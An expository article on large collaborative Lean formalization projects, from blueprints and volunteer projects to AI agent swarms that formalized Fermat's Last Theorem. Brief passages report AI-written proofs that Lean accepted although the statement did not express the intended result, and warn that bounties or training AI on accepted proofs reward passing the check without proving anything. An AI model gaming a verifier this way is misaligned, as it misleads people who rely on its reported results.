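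The team first split the proof into a technical theorem and a proof that the main theorem follows from it. They finished the first part in May 2021 with the help of a blueprint, and the second on 14 July 2022. About a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists took part. In *blogpost* (Commelin, 2022), the discussion of the announcement, Ben Toner counts 3,400 lemmas and 2,360 definitions in roughly 73,000 lines of code. The automatic build had been checking that the technical theorem contained no `sorry`. Two days after the project finished, Commelin asked Toner to have it check the main theorem instead.

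Commelin and Topaz call the team's method spec-driven development and describe it as a recursive procedure:

1. Choose a target, such as a definition, a construction or a theorem.
2. Where appropriate, write a specification for it.
3. Break the target and its specification into simpler parts.
4. Repeat the procedure with each part as the new target.

The recursion stops when someone can prove or construct a part directly. Until then, the part contains a `sorry`, which Commelin and Topaz describe as a unit of "mathematical debt" and which the team eventually has to replace with the missing proof or construction.

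One of their examples concerns condensed abelian groups, the basic objects of the new theory. The team needed to know that these objects form an abelian category, which roughly means that the standard tools of algebra work for them. They declared this with a `sorry` and added one property to the specification, about how to add two maps. They then split the first target into six parts, such as showing that every map has a kernel, which made seven targets in total. One contributor could then define addition so that the added property was true by definition. That would settle two targets and leave five that different people could work on separately.

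### Where to cut

Flyspeck and the Liquid Tensor Experiment suggest that short lemmas are better. Hales reports in his book that several short proofs are easier to formalize than a few intricate ones. A volunteer is also more likely to take on a task that fits into an evening, and less work is wasted if they give up. But every blueprint entry needs a LaTeX statement, a Lean statement and someone to check that the two agree, so not every trivial step is worth an entry. Contributors can add small helper lemmas that never appear in the blueprint.

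The statement also has to be complete in itself. A paper may begin a section with "we assume that G is infinite" and not repeat it in the lemmas that follow. A volunteer who takes one of those lemmas from the graph may never see that sentence, so the blueprint has to include the assumption in every statement that needs it.

It also helps if each lemma depends on few others. A contributor has to understand every statement they cite, and a later correction to any of them may break their proof. A new concept adds even more work, because it needs its own library of basic lemmas. Hales and colleagues therefore organized the Flyspeck proof around a small number of major concepts.

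A long chain of dependencies is less of a problem than in most projects, because 50 people can prove 50 lemmas at the same time, even if each lemma depends on the one before it. A missing definition does hold people up, because nobody can state a lemma in Lean until its terms are defined there, at least as placeholders.

Most of the work of dividing a proof well falls to whoever writes the blueprint. While Hales was revising his proof for Flyspeck, the text grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared that it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal found a better way to divide the space around the balls, which made a much shorter text possible. Every week Hales considered whether to revise the mathematics or formalize what he had, and until shortly before the end he concluded that revising would help more. Even then the book needed an 84-page appendix of further details. Flyspeck may be an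 extreme case, since Hales was working with a new proof that hadn't been through the usual refereeing. Formalizing a polished textbook proof should take less rewriting.

The Flyspeck team also corrected hundreds of small errors in the proof and one significant error in its most technically difficult part.

Authors rarely finish the plan before the proving starts. kirancodes.me's *How to (actually) prove it* animates the histories of several blueprints. In Tao's project, new entries often appeared in bursts, presumably because someone had sketched another part of the proof. They then gradually turned green. The graph for sphere eversion grew as clusters of finished lemmas that the authors connected later. The graph for a human-led project on Fermat's Last Theorem was in separate pieces for most of its history, which suggests that its authors were still working out how to divide the proof.

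### When the blueprint and the code disagree

A project with a blueprint describes the same proof twice, once in LaTeX and once in Lean, and people have to keep the two descriptions consistent. The Flyspeck team put considerable effort into this, even with their seven-letter codes. In Massot's software, people type the `\leanok` and `\uses` tags by hand. Tao says in Han's discussion that `\leanok` changes a colour and adds a check mark, and that he thinks it does nothing else. In 2023 nothing checked whether the `\uses` tags formed a cycle. The software now has a command that checks whether every Lean name in the blueprint exists, but a theorem that exists can still contain a `sorry`.

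These mistakes waste people's time. For example, a volunteer might start on a lemma that someone has already proved or that the proof no longer needs. But the mistakes can't make Lean accept a false theorem, because the kernel never reads the blueprint.

The graph depends only on tags, so people can draw one for a subject unrelated to Lean. In 2022, a Lean community member asked how to use the software for a technical and scientific project. Massot moved the graph into a separate plugin in January 2024 (*blueprint changes*, Massot, 2024). But outside a proof assistant, a green oval means only that someone marked the step as done.

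*LeanArchitect* (Zhu, Monticone and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that generates most of this information from the Lean code. An author attaches a `@[blueprint]` tag to a definition or theorem, together with its description in ordinary mathematical language. The tool then traces what the Lean code uses, stopping at any other tagged item or axiom. It leaves the proof unmarked if it finds `sorryAx` on the way, but marks it as done if the only `sorry` is inside another tagged lemma. The mark therefore shows that a proof is locally complete, even if it is not yet fully proved, so ruzsa-nonneg would get its `\leanok` automatically while ruzsa-diff was still waiting for a proof.

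Zhu and colleagues tested a conversion script on five large projects and found mistakes in blueprints that people had maintained by hand. The blueprint for Carleson's theorem, a result about Fourier series, included a lemma that the proof didn't use, because the Lean code used a related one instead. In a project on Brownian motion, the graph showed a lemma as unused when other results depended on it. Some blueprints also failed to mark results that were already in Mathlib. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many such mistakes there were, so it's unclear how far the blueprints diverge from the Lean code.

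One of the five, a large project on the prime number theorem, switched to the new tool in January 2026. The conversion took about a day, though contributors with open pull requests had to update them by hand. Even with the new tool, an entry that exists only in LaTeX needs hand-written tags until someone writes the Lean statement. For a lemma without a proof, the author can list the results the proof is expected to use. An AI system can draft these entries as well as a person can.

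An automatically generated graph shows which lemmas a proof used, and a person who knows the plan can compare those with the lemmas it should have needed. Tao did this with a lemma for Erdős problem 392 in the prime number theorem project. An AI system had supplied a proof, and Lean had accepted it. But the graph showed that the proof didn't use any of the surrounding lemmas, which were there to help prove it. Tao concluded that the lemma's statement was valid Lean but didn't express the intended result.

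## Three projects that accepted proofs from strangers

Terence Tao and three co-authors proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture in November 2023. On 12 November, days after they released the paper, Tao launched a project to formalize the proof in Lean, and volunteers finished it on 5 December. Tao then started a much larger project to settle 22 million small questions in algebra. Meanwhile, a team at Imperial College London began a multi-year effort to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. All three projects let anyone submit proofs, but contributors needed very different amounts of knowledge for each.

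### The Freiman–Ruzsa project

The theorem is about sets of equal-length strings of 0s and 1s. Adding two strings means adding each position separately, without carrying, so 1 + 1 = 0. The four strings 0000, 0001, 0010 and 0011 form a subgroup, which means the sum of any two of them is again one of the four. The strings 0001, 0010, 0100 and 1000 don't form a subgroup, and adding them in pairs (or to themselves) gives seven different sums.

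Suppose the number of different sums is at most K times the number of strings in the set. Then, by the theorem, at most 2K¹² shifted copies of some subgroup no larger than the set are enough to cover the set. (Shifting a subgroup means adding the same string to each of its members.) So a set that grows little under addition must be close to one that doesn't grow at all. The word "polynomial" in the theorem's name refers to the bound 2K¹², which improved on earlier bounds that grew faster than any fixed power of K.

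Tao (2023), in *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?*, estimated that he wrote only about 5% of the code. He spent most of his time organizing the blueprint and coordinating contributors. He posted lists of open tasks in the project's chat, and volunteers claimed them first come, first served. He broke the build many times because he used his administrator privileges to skip the automatic checks that everyone else's work had to pass.

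The maintainers merged work from some people they had never met. Tao thanked 19 people, one of whom appears only under the username llllvvuu. This contributor described themselves as a hobbyist who hadn't found another way to engage with mathematics since college.

A week into the project, Tao (2023) wrote that Lean and the blueprint together achieved a remarkable amount of "decoupling". Contributors could prove a lemma without fully understanding the overall proof. Mathematicians who understood the proof could work on the blueprint without knowing how Lean works, and Lean experts could improve the code without knowing the field. If two participants disagreed about a fine point, they could discuss one precisely stated step, even if their backgrounds were quite different.

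The project's history largely supports this. Tao reported afterwards that many contributors worked outside additive combinatorics, the theorem's field. One of them, Rémy Degenne, wrote more than 5,000 lines of code establishing basic facts about entropy, which the paper recalls in an appendix. None of that code concerned the main part of the paper. But Yaël Dillies, who had set up the project in 48 hours, thought the Lean community's many experts in probability were instrumental. Decoupling let people contribute without knowing additive combinatorics, but the project still needed people who knew probability and Lean.

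It also depended on the blueprint. Floris van Doorn, who wrote some of the formal proofs, said that proofs are hard to write in enough detail for an outsider to formalize one lemma without knowing its context. He said this blueprint was detailed enough to make that quite easy, "at least for a Lean expert". Tao came to think of a blueprint as a kind of programming language that people translate into Lean by hand. Massot, who wrote the blueprint software, said that vague mathematical understanding slows a project more than technical trouble with Lean does.

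Even this blueprint sometimes omitted standard hypotheses such as measurability, a technical condition that probability theory needs, and some of its dependencies were wrong. The volunteers fixed these problems easily. They found only very minor typos in the original paper. The slowest steps to complete were those that mathematicians would call obvious in a paper, and near the end the team struggled to prove properties of independent random variables.

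### Twenty-two million questions about equations

In the Freiman–Ruzsa project, Tao knew the whole proof before he invited anyone to help. He launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024 to see whether a large group could work the same way on unanswered questions.

An equational law is a statement that two expressions are equal whatever values their letters take. One example is the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, where ◇ stands for any operation that combines two things into one. Addition obeys this law, but subtraction doesn't. The project asked which laws imply which others.

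Under the law x ◇ y = z ◇ w, the operation always gives the same result. This law implies the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, because one can choose z to be y and w to be x. The commutative law doesn't imply the associative law, x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z, and one counterexample is enough to show this. Let x ◇ y be the average of x and y, which doesn't depend on their order. Then 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 4) = 0 ◇ 2 = 1, but (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 4 = 0 ◇ 4 = 2.

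There are 4,694 different laws that use the operation at most four times. Each could imply any of the others, which makes 22,028,942 possible implications. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group settled all of them by 14 April 2025. About 37% are true.

The group didn't need a separate proof for each implication. If law A implies law B and B implies C, then A implies C. Reversing the order of the operation throughout both laws of a true implication also gives another true implication. With these two rules, the group could derive more than 8 million true implications from 10,657 that needed a direct proof. The group also formalized 586,925 refutations of false implications, and a single counterexample often supplied many of them. A search through operations on sets of at most four elements found 524 examples that together refuted more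 than 13 million implications.

Automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs, found most of the direct proofs of true implications. Many ran outside Lean, so participants wrote programs to translate the results into Lean proofs. Nobody had to trust the provers or the translators, because Lean checked the final proofs. Large language models played a small part at the time. In one case, ChatGPT guessed a set of rules for simplifying expressions under one law, and Lean verified the guess, which settled everything that law implied.

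About two dozen of the false implications each needed their own delicate construction. The hardest took several months, and several contributors wrote its final Lean proof, which is just over 4,000 lines long.

Participants also trained a neural network to predict whether one law implies another. It was right 99.7% of the time, but that still left about 66,000 wrong answers. Since the group derived most implications from others, even a few errors in the starting set could have produced many more.

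Formalizing all 22 million implications as separate theorems would have taken too long to compile, so ordinary programs outside Lean apply the two rules to fill in the rest. The rules are simple, and a mistake in these programs seems unlikely. But Lean has checked only the theorems they start from, so anyone who relies on the finished table also relies on the programs. Bolan and colleagues note that one could in principle prove the whole result as a single theorem inside Lean.

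### Why human moderators could not have done it

Mathematicians had run open collaborations before. In the Polymath projects, which Timothy Gowers began in 2009, anyone could suggest ideas for solving a research problem on blogs and wikis. Human moderators reviewed and combined the contributions. Bolan and colleagues argue that this method couldn't have handled the more than 20 million statements in their project.

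A rough calculation supports them. A moderator who spent one minute on each implication and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 180 years. Checking only the 597,582 results the group formalized would still take about five years. A moderator could instead check the programs that produced the proofs, but the contributors used many programs, and the moderator would have to understand each one well enough to vouch for everything it produced.

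The Busy Beaver Challenge was a closer precedent. A Turing machine is an idealized computer with a short list of instructions, and some run forever. The fifth Busy Beaver number is the largest number of steps that a machine with five internal states can take before stopping, when started with an empty memory. Volunteers analysed about 180 million machines and showed that the number is 47,176,870. They wrote the final proof in Coq, another proof assistant. In both projects, contributors had to settle a huge number of similar cases, and a computer could check each one without a person reading it.

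### Working without a known proof

A blueprint normally describes a proof that its authors already know. The Equational Theories Project had a precise list of implications to settle but no proofs to plan, so contributors couldn't use a dependency graph to guide the work. Instead, they tagged each Lean theorem that settled an implication, and a program collected the tagged theorems and updated a public count of the implications that remained. People found ideas that settled whole groups of implications at once, rather than working through a graph lemma by lemma.

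The blueprint was still useful for difficult cases. When someone had an ordinary-language proof of a hard result, the group wrote it into the blueprint and then formalized it. For the hardest result, the group went back and forth between the two versions several times. The blueprint also became the only complete record of the techniques used.

More than fifty people in several time zones took part, and Bolan and colleagues write that the group couldn't have the mutual trust of a small team whose members know each other. Contributors claimed tasks and submitted pull requests much as in the Freiman–Ruzsa project. Tao had managed the claims by hand in that project, but here scripts tracked them and allowed only one per task. The server rebuilt the project and ran two more checking programs, and a maintainer reviewed the code before merging it.

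Volunteers also helped write the rules. According to the Lean community's chat archive, Vlad Tsyrklevich proposed in September 2024 that contributors submit the smallest set of implications from which the rest of their results followed. He offered to add the rule himself if nobody objected. The project's paper lists no affiliation for at least six of its authors, including Tsyrklevich.

The subject made participation easier. Volunteers needed some familiarity with abstract algebra but not a graduate degree. They could start proving things as soon as the basic definition of an operation was in Lean, whereas the Freiman–Ruzsa team had spent a lot of effort in its first few days deciding how to set up entropy. Each person could also work on a few implications with one technique, without relying on anyone else's work. A technique that failed on the hardest questions might still settle some easier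 ones.

Bolan and colleagues regret starting with too few maintainers. The group developed a theory of one basic algebraic object before realizing that Mathlib already had it, and by then they didn't think switching was worthwhile. They recommend assembling a team of maintainers before inviting the public.

### Reducing Fermat's Last Theorem to the 1980s

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, by contrast faced a known proof that is too long for most people to understand. His *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?* (2026) puts the full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem at between 2,000 and 3,000 pages. When he applied for a grant in 2023, typical formalization projects covered a few hundred pages at most.

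The papers in which Wiles and Taylor completed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem are only about 150 pages long, but they cite a great deal of earlier work. Buzzard therefore proposed to formalize only a proof that the theorem follows from a precise list of theorems known in the 1980s. The list includes a theorem that Barry Mazur proved in the 1970s, which the project planned to assume.

Lean can verify this implication by itself, but anyone who concludes that Fermat's Last Theorem is true must also rely on journals and experts for the older theorems. The project's organizers could accept proofs from strangers because they trusted the older literature.

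According to Imperial College London's project page, *Fermat's Last Theorem*, Richard Taylor planned almost the entire route in discussions with Buzzard. The route is a modern variant of the original proof and uses ideas that Chandrashekhar Khare and Jean-Pierre Wintenberger developed this century. The EPSRC, a British public funder, is supporting the work until September 2029 with a grant that Buzzard puts at £1 million over five years.

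The FLT project adopted the Equational Theories workflow, including its human review. Pietro Monticone had the system ready for the FLT team by 16 October 2024, according to the Lean community's chat archive, weeks after Equational Theories began. The project asks contributors in its guide to link each pull request to a listed task. The repository for Buzzard and Taylor's *FLT* (2025) had received 744 pull requests from 57 people by around the end of 2025.

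Buzzard spent most of 2025 working with several collaborators on automorphic forms, which are highly symmetric functions that appear throughout the proof. They proved that a certain space of these functions is finite-dimensional. Mathematicians had known this since the 1960s, so he could have assumed it, but he wanted the definitions involved to become part of Mathlib. In 2026 he began writing out the detailed argument that leads from what was known in the 1980s to the theorem. He expected contributors to this part would probably need to be at least PhD students in number theory.

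A blueprint can't make these tasks much easier for outsiders, because many of the tasks start with a missing definition. Mathlib's definition of a Riemannian manifold, a kind of curved space, took many months of thought, experiment and review. Lean can check whether a lemma has been proved, but people have to judge whether a definition is the right one.

In April 2026 Buzzard was confident of reaching the 1980s by 2029, but he couldn't see a path to formalizing the rest by then. Five months later Anthropic's AI agents finished a Lean proof of the whole theorem. In a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard congratulated them and said his project would continue, because the agents had followed a 1995 exposition rather than the modern proof. He had also promised his funder that he would add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and create a document for exploring the modern proof.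 A December profile on a Chinese news site, 凤凰网's *拥抱AI后，他是世界上最快乐的数学家* (2026), reports that he is still working on both.

### How much trust the projects still needed

None of the projects had to decide whether a contributor was a good mathematician before accepting a proof. The best evidence that Lean's check mattered comes from the Equational Theories Project, where many of the informal proofs contained significant errors. People could suggest informal proofs freely because a wrong one would fail in Lean. The Freiman–Ruzsa project is weaker evidence, since the paper it formalized turned out to have almost no mistakes.

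But the maintainers still reviewed what they merged. In the Equational Theories Project, they were responsible for all the code, including proofs that Lean had already accepted. They looked for tactics that would have made the result depend on more than the kernel, and for proofs that a later version of Mathlib might break. They also checked the basic definitions and theorem statements. Little of this review repeats the kernel's work. But every contribution to the main repository was meant to pass both kinds of check, so we can't tell from these projects what would have happened if the maintainers had merged everything that passed the automatic check. Even in *Tau Ceti*, a newer library in which AI systems write all the code, people direct and review the plans, according to its sponsors, the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative.

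Many of the contributors were also well known. Utensil Song, who had adapted the blueprint software for the current version of Lean, pointed out in Tao's discussion that a significant portion of Mathlib's Lean experts had joined the Freiman–Ruzsa project. They solved technical problems much faster than an ordinary team could, and Song concluded that the model wouldn't scale. Contributors without an affiliation are not necessarily beginners either. Nicholas Carlini, who is listed without one on the Equational Theories paper, is a well-known computer-security researcher.

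The projects' fame helped attract these people. Massot said that Peter Scholze or Tao could launch a project and instantly get 15 people to work on it, but that for others "it simply doesn't work". The sphere eversion project and a project on a special case of Fermat's Last Theorem both finished, though much more slowly. Dillies had a blueprint for another combinatorics result at the time and was basically its only contributor. That project used the same software and belonged to the same online community, so a blueprint alone evidently doesn't attract volunteers. Commelin added that it was unclear how the mathematical community would credit people who formalize other people's proofs, or whether the work would help them find jobs.

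These comparisons suggest that an organizer's reputation affects how many people offer help and how quickly, but not whether their proofs are valid. A little-known mathematician can also safely accept a proof from a stranger.

Nobody is known to have attacked any of the three projects, and volunteers had little reason to. The tasks were small and unpaid, and a false proof would have embarrassed its author if anyone noticed. The organizers of the Equational Theories Project took precautions against proofs that exploit weaknesses in Lean, with AI tools in mind. But a smooth project with friendly volunteers is little evidence of how well its defences would work against someone trying to get a false proof accepted.

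While reflecting on the Freiman–Ruzsa project, Tao raised the idea of bounties for proofs of lemmas, but warned that people can often game such measures. A bounty would attract more strangers, but it would also reward anyone who found a way to pass the check without proving the lemma. Training an AI system to produce accepted proofs creates a similar incentive. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run extra tests on AI-generated Lean code before believing that it proves what its authors claim.

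## AI agents as contributors and the machine-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In 2026, AI agents wrote nearly all the code in several large Lean projects. An agent is a language model that can use tools, so it can edit a file, run Lean on it, read the error messages and try again. A team without a famous organizer may struggle to find volunteers, but anyone with enough money can start a thousand agents in a day. Lean checks their proofs the same way it checks a person's. But the first large groups of agents wasted much of their effort because they interfered with each other's work.

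### Thirty thousand agents in one repository

One way to divide a proof among agents is to write all its statements in a set of files, put `sorry` in place of each proof, and give every agent a `sorry` to replace. Chen and colleagues argue that this approach doesn't scale, and they designed Prove2Me to avoid it. When an agent edits a file, Lean has to recompile every file that depends on it, even if only a proof has changed. Agents that edit the same files also interfere with each other, and someone has to merge their changes in order. If each merge needed a 30-minute build, for example, a server that tested one change at a time could accept at most 48 a day.

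A team at Meta met these problems when it used many AI agents to formalize a 500-page graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the work took a week and about 30,000 runs of Claude Opus 4.5. Some agents wrote statements and left the proofs as `sorry`, others supplied proofs, and reviewer agents examined each change before it entered the shared repository. The agents finished all 340 definitions and theorems the team had targeted, at an estimated cost of $100,000, or about $300 each.

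Only about 12% of the runs ended with a merged change. Restarts cut off some 6,000 runs, which had used around half of all input tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). Nearly 4,700 more runs stopped because another task had to be finished first. The agents often noted these dependencies in comments without being asked, but the software that assigned the work did not use the notes and put the blocked tasks back in the queue.

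Merging was another bottleneck. By the time an agent's work reached the front of the queue, the main code had often changed, so the agent had to revise the work and queue again. Some agents gave up and filed an issue describing the problem. The system then started more agents to deal with the issue, and they joined the same queue.

Sharing a repository didn't stop agents from duplicating work either. Three chapters needed the same kind of partition, a way of writing a number as a sum, and agents defined it separately in each. When they noticed, they wrote a shared definition, and two of the chapters eventually switched to it. The third had 8,000 lines of code built on its own definition, so the agents proved it equivalent to the shared one and left both in place.

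Gloeckle and colleagues concluded that a graph of task dependencies would make the work more efficient, and several of them joined the team that built one. *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale* (Rammal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. One long-running agent, the orchestrator, turns a textbook into a graph of tasks. Other agents start a task only when the tasks it depends on are complete. The merge queue tests a batch of changes together and, if the build fails, keeps splitting the batch to find the faulty change. Finding one bad change among 64 takes six more builds.

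The team ran the system on 26 textbooks for about a week each, and stopped work on a book once further successes became too expensive. The system formalized 2,855 of 4,007 target statements, or 71%, in 484,000 lines of Lean. The share ranged from 99% for a course on real analysis to 40% for one on Lie groups. A target counts towards the 71% even if its proof cites another target that still contains `sorry`, so the share of fully proved statements may be lower.

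Over long runs, as its record of the project grew, the orchestrator also wrote vaguer tasks and sometimes stopped assigning the difficult ones. Rammal and colleagues got better results by having a new agent analyze each failure as its only task.

### One card for each statement

Prove2Me divides work into cards instead of using shared files. Each card holds one theorem statement in Lean, the imports needed to understand it, and a description in ordinary language. The Lean statement ends in `sorry`. An agent proves it by submitting a separate file containing a theorem named `solution` with exactly the same type, and different agents can submit different proofs of the same card.

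Because published statements can't change, a new proof of a lemma never forces anyone to recompile the work that uses it. But an agent that finds a mistake in a statement has to publish a corrected card and redirect any proofs that imported the old one. In the Fermat run, Claude's labels for cards include "P2 v6", which suggests some statements went through several versions.

An agent can also submit a disproof, which is a proof of the statement's negation. Everyone else then knows to stop trying to prove the statement. In the case of the missing boundary condition, the disproof led another agent to publish a correct version.

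An agent connects a big theorem to smaller ones by submitting a proof-sketch, the platform's name for a proof that imports other cards, proved or not. Each unproved import becomes an open task. When the last one is proved, the big theorem is complete, with no further submission needed.

### The Sensitivity Conjecture as a proof-sketch

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with Hao Huang's theorem about cubes of any dimension. The corners of an n-dimensional cube are the 2ⁿ strings of n zeros and ones, and two corners are neighbours if their strings differ in exactly one place. The strings with an even number of ones make up half the corners, and no two of them are neighbours. Huang proved that any set of more than half the corners includes a corner with at least √n neighbours in the set. For an ordinary cube, n is 3 and √3 is about 1.7, so any five corners include one with at least two neighbours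 among the other four.

The proof uses a matrix A with one row and one column for each corner. An entry is 1 or −1 if its two corners are neighbours, and 0 otherwise. An eigenvalue of A is a number λ for which Av = λv for some nonzero vector v. Huang's argument needs three lemmas:

- Spectrum: with the right choice of signs, half of A's 2ⁿ eigenvalues are √n and half are −√n.
- Interlacing: if you keep only m rows of a symmetric N × N matrix, and the same m columns, the largest eigenvalue of what remains is at least the (N − m + 1)th largest eigenvalue of the original.
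- Degree bound: if a symmetric matrix has entries 0, 1 and −1, and they are nonzero only between neighbours, then some corner has at least as many neighbours as the largest eigenvalue.

The proof-sketch combines them by choosing 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 corners and keeping only their rows and columns of A. Here N = 2ⁿ and m = 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1, so N − m + 1 = 2ⁿ⁻¹. Interlacing then implies that the largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix is at least the 2ⁿ⁻¹th largest eigenvalue of A, which is √n by the spectrum lemma. The degree bound implies that some chosen corner has at least √n chosen neighbours. The sketch also imports the helper lemma, which confirms that A's nonzero entries match the edges of the cube.

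An agent can prove the interlacing lemma without knowing anything about cubes, since the lemma is a general fact about symmetric matrices. But two agents could easily state it in incompatible ways, for example by numbering the eigenvalues from 0 in one version and from 1 in the other. A proof written for one version can't directly use the other, which is the same problem the swarm had with its three definitions of a partition.

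Prove2Me handles this with milestones. Each project, called a mission, has a human captain who lists its main intermediate results as milestones in ordinary mathematical language, usually copied from the source paper. The captain links each milestone to one card as its official Lean version, and agents build on that card instead of writing their own version. The interlacing and spectrum lemmas are two of the four milestones in the sensitivity mission. Milestones also give a new agent somewhere to start in the middle of a large proof.

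For other results, agents search the descriptions of existing cards before publishing a new one. The platform gives contributors credit when they prove an open card and when someone else's proof imports a statement they published.

### Eleven days in August

Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher whose group at Columbia University helped build Prove2Me, wanted to see whether Claude could make progress on Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Anthropic, several attempts failed. The agents had some early success but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab, the Columbia lab behind the platform, adds that the agents duplicated each other's work. About 7% of the finished proof, excluding boilerplate, came from these failed attempts.

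Peng's team then moved the project to Prove2Me. An agent could now see on the shared graph which statements were proved and which were open, without remembering what had happened days earlier. Dozens of agents worked in parallel and decided for themselves how to divide the theorem.

People wrote the one-line Lean statement of the theorem but no other Lean or mathematics. They also sent the agents occasional instructions, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". But the agents built on a lot of human work. They followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's proof by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, used Mathlib throughout, and adapted 106 files from the Imperial project and an earlier formalization of a special case. Buzzard points out on his blog, Xena, that the agents' main argument works only for prime exponents of 17 or more. The earlier formalization covers every odd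 prime below 37, so together they cover all odd prime exponents.

Wiles's proof supposes that Fermat's equation has a solution and uses it to build an elliptic curve, a curve defined by a certain kind of cubic equation. Three of the main stages are:

- Mazur's theorem, which shows that the curve's symmetries can't be broken down into simpler ones in a particular way;
- modularity lifting, the core of Wiles's and Taylor's work, which helps show that the curve corresponds to a modular form, a highly symmetric function;
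- Ribet's theorem, which then produces a modular form of a type that doesn't exist. This contradiction proves Fermat's Last Theorem.

The run began in the early hours of 7 August 2026. Anthropic's timeline of the Lean proof records about 2,100 proved theorems on the second day and more than 10,000 on the sixth. On the seventh day, the number of proved theorems that the final theorem depended on dropped, because the agents had rearranged the dependency graph and no longer needed some of them.

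The agents were poor at predicting how long work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, and they finished it that evening. They had expected another step to take weeks, but it took just over two hours, mainly because one agent had already proved the hard part in a different form. They also underestimated work. One agent estimated that a lemma would take days, but another noticed that its proof needed Ribet's theorem, which the project had estimated would take months.

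By the ninth day, the agents had finished all sixteen steps of one part of the argument, but that part still depended on a foundational result that nobody had proved. Much of the proof was in this state until the end. At 10 p.m. on 17 August, an agent proved the last open statement. Within seconds the platform marked everything that depended on it as proved, including Ribet's theorem, modularity lifting and Fermat's Last Theorem, because the proof-sketches connecting them were already in place.

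The agents had proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,511 of them. The proof is about 13 million lines long and includes roughly 533,000 small lemmas inside the proof files. Because the platform had checked each card separately, the team rechecked the whole proof over the next few days. Buzzard later compiled it himself.

The model, an internal one that Anthropic describes as roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, wrote about six billion output tokens. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculates that these would cost $300,000 at Fable 5.1's list price. That figure excludes input tokens, which accounted for most of the cost of the textbook swarm, so the full bill at list prices could have been several times higher. Anthropic hasn't published its own costs, which are presumably below list price.

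### Better models or better coordination?

Contributors also finished several smaller Prove2Me missions between mid-June and the end of July 2026. The table compares these missions with the larger projects. The figures for the missions come from Chen and colleagues.

| Project | Model | Agents | Lines of Lean | Time | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics textbook (Gloeckle and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 30,000 runs | 130,000 | 7 days | $100,000 |
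| 26 textbooks (Rammal and colleagues) | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | Thousands | 484,000 | About a week per book | No total published |
| Prove2Me: textbook on bandit algorithms | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 151,000 | 13 days | $400 |
| Prove2Me: paper on matrix completion | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 | 9 | 81,000 | 16 days | $600 |
| Prove2Me: theorem in complexity theory | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 | 55,000 | 8 days | $400 |
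| Prove2Me: textbook on linear optimization | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 17,000 | 7 days | $200 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Internal Anthropic model | Dozens | 13 million | 11 days | Not published |

Six agents on Prove2Me wrote more Lean than 30,000 runs had written for Meta's textbook, at a small fraction of the price, but several differences make the comparison much less favourable to the platform. The $400 is the price of two monthly subscriptions, which may not reflect the cost of the computing, while the $100,000 is an estimate at metered rates. The source texts differ in difficulty, and a single long-lived agent may do the work of many short runs. The Prove2Me missions also used newer models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the effect of better models from that of better coordination, and that doing so would require keeping the model fixed and varying only the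 harness, the software that runs the agents and assigns their work.

The Fermat run has the same problem. Anthropic attributes the success to the switch to Prove2Me, but it doesn't state which model the failed attempts used, and the successful run also had a new harness. The Next Web goes further than Anthropic's account, writing that the same model failed without Prove2Me and succeeded with it, so that coordination was the only difference.

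The best evidence comes from experiments by Rammal and colleagues on a combinatorics text with 39 targets. With the harness fixed and a budget of 1.2 billion tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 92% of the targets and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 46%. They then fixed the model and removed parts of the harness, with a budget of 600 million tokens:

| Harness | Targets completed |
|---|---|
| Complete | 77% |
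| No orchestrator to revise the plan | 64% |
| No agent to learn from failed attempts | 57% |
| No agent to evaluate targets after each merge | 51% |

Both the model and the coordination clearly mattered on this one short text. The experiment doesn't measure the value of a shared graph, because the version without an orchestrator still used a graph drawn up at the start. Nobody has published a test that removes the graph and keeps everything else the same. The early Fermat attempts suggest that a graph helps a great deal with a proof of that size, but they don't show how much of the success was due to it.

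Smaller groups can now formalize substantial theorems too. Anthropic reports that agents running on three personal subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem using Prove2Me (the theorem is that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes).

### The cost of isolation

About two weeks after the Fermat run, Anthropic asked Claude to compare the proof with the Imperial project's code. Claude's answer, published with the timeline of the Lean proof, contains most of the available figures on the quality of the proof's code. No outside audit has confirmed these figures, although a model assessing its own work would be unlikely to invent these particular faults.

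Roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files are word-for-word copies of a statement in another proof file. About a fifth of the lines in those files are copies of definitions or proofs from elsewhere, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files.

This duplication follows from how Prove2Me divides the work. A proof can import any published card, but not the small lemmas inside another agent's proof file, of which there are about 18 for every card. This rule lets agents ignore the inside of each other's proofs. But an agent who needs one of those lemmas has to prove it again or copy it, unless someone publishes it as a card, which takes more effort than copying a few lines.

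Lean checks every copy, so the theorem is no less certain, but the copies make the code hard to maintain. Lean and Mathlib change often, and a change that breaks a lemma's proof can break every copy of it. When the code moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching version of Mathlib, 26% of the proof files had to change and 19% needed individual repairs. Many files also begin with generated code that switches off some of Lean's automatic features, so that nothing outside the file affects the proof. This code makes up 31% of the total size.

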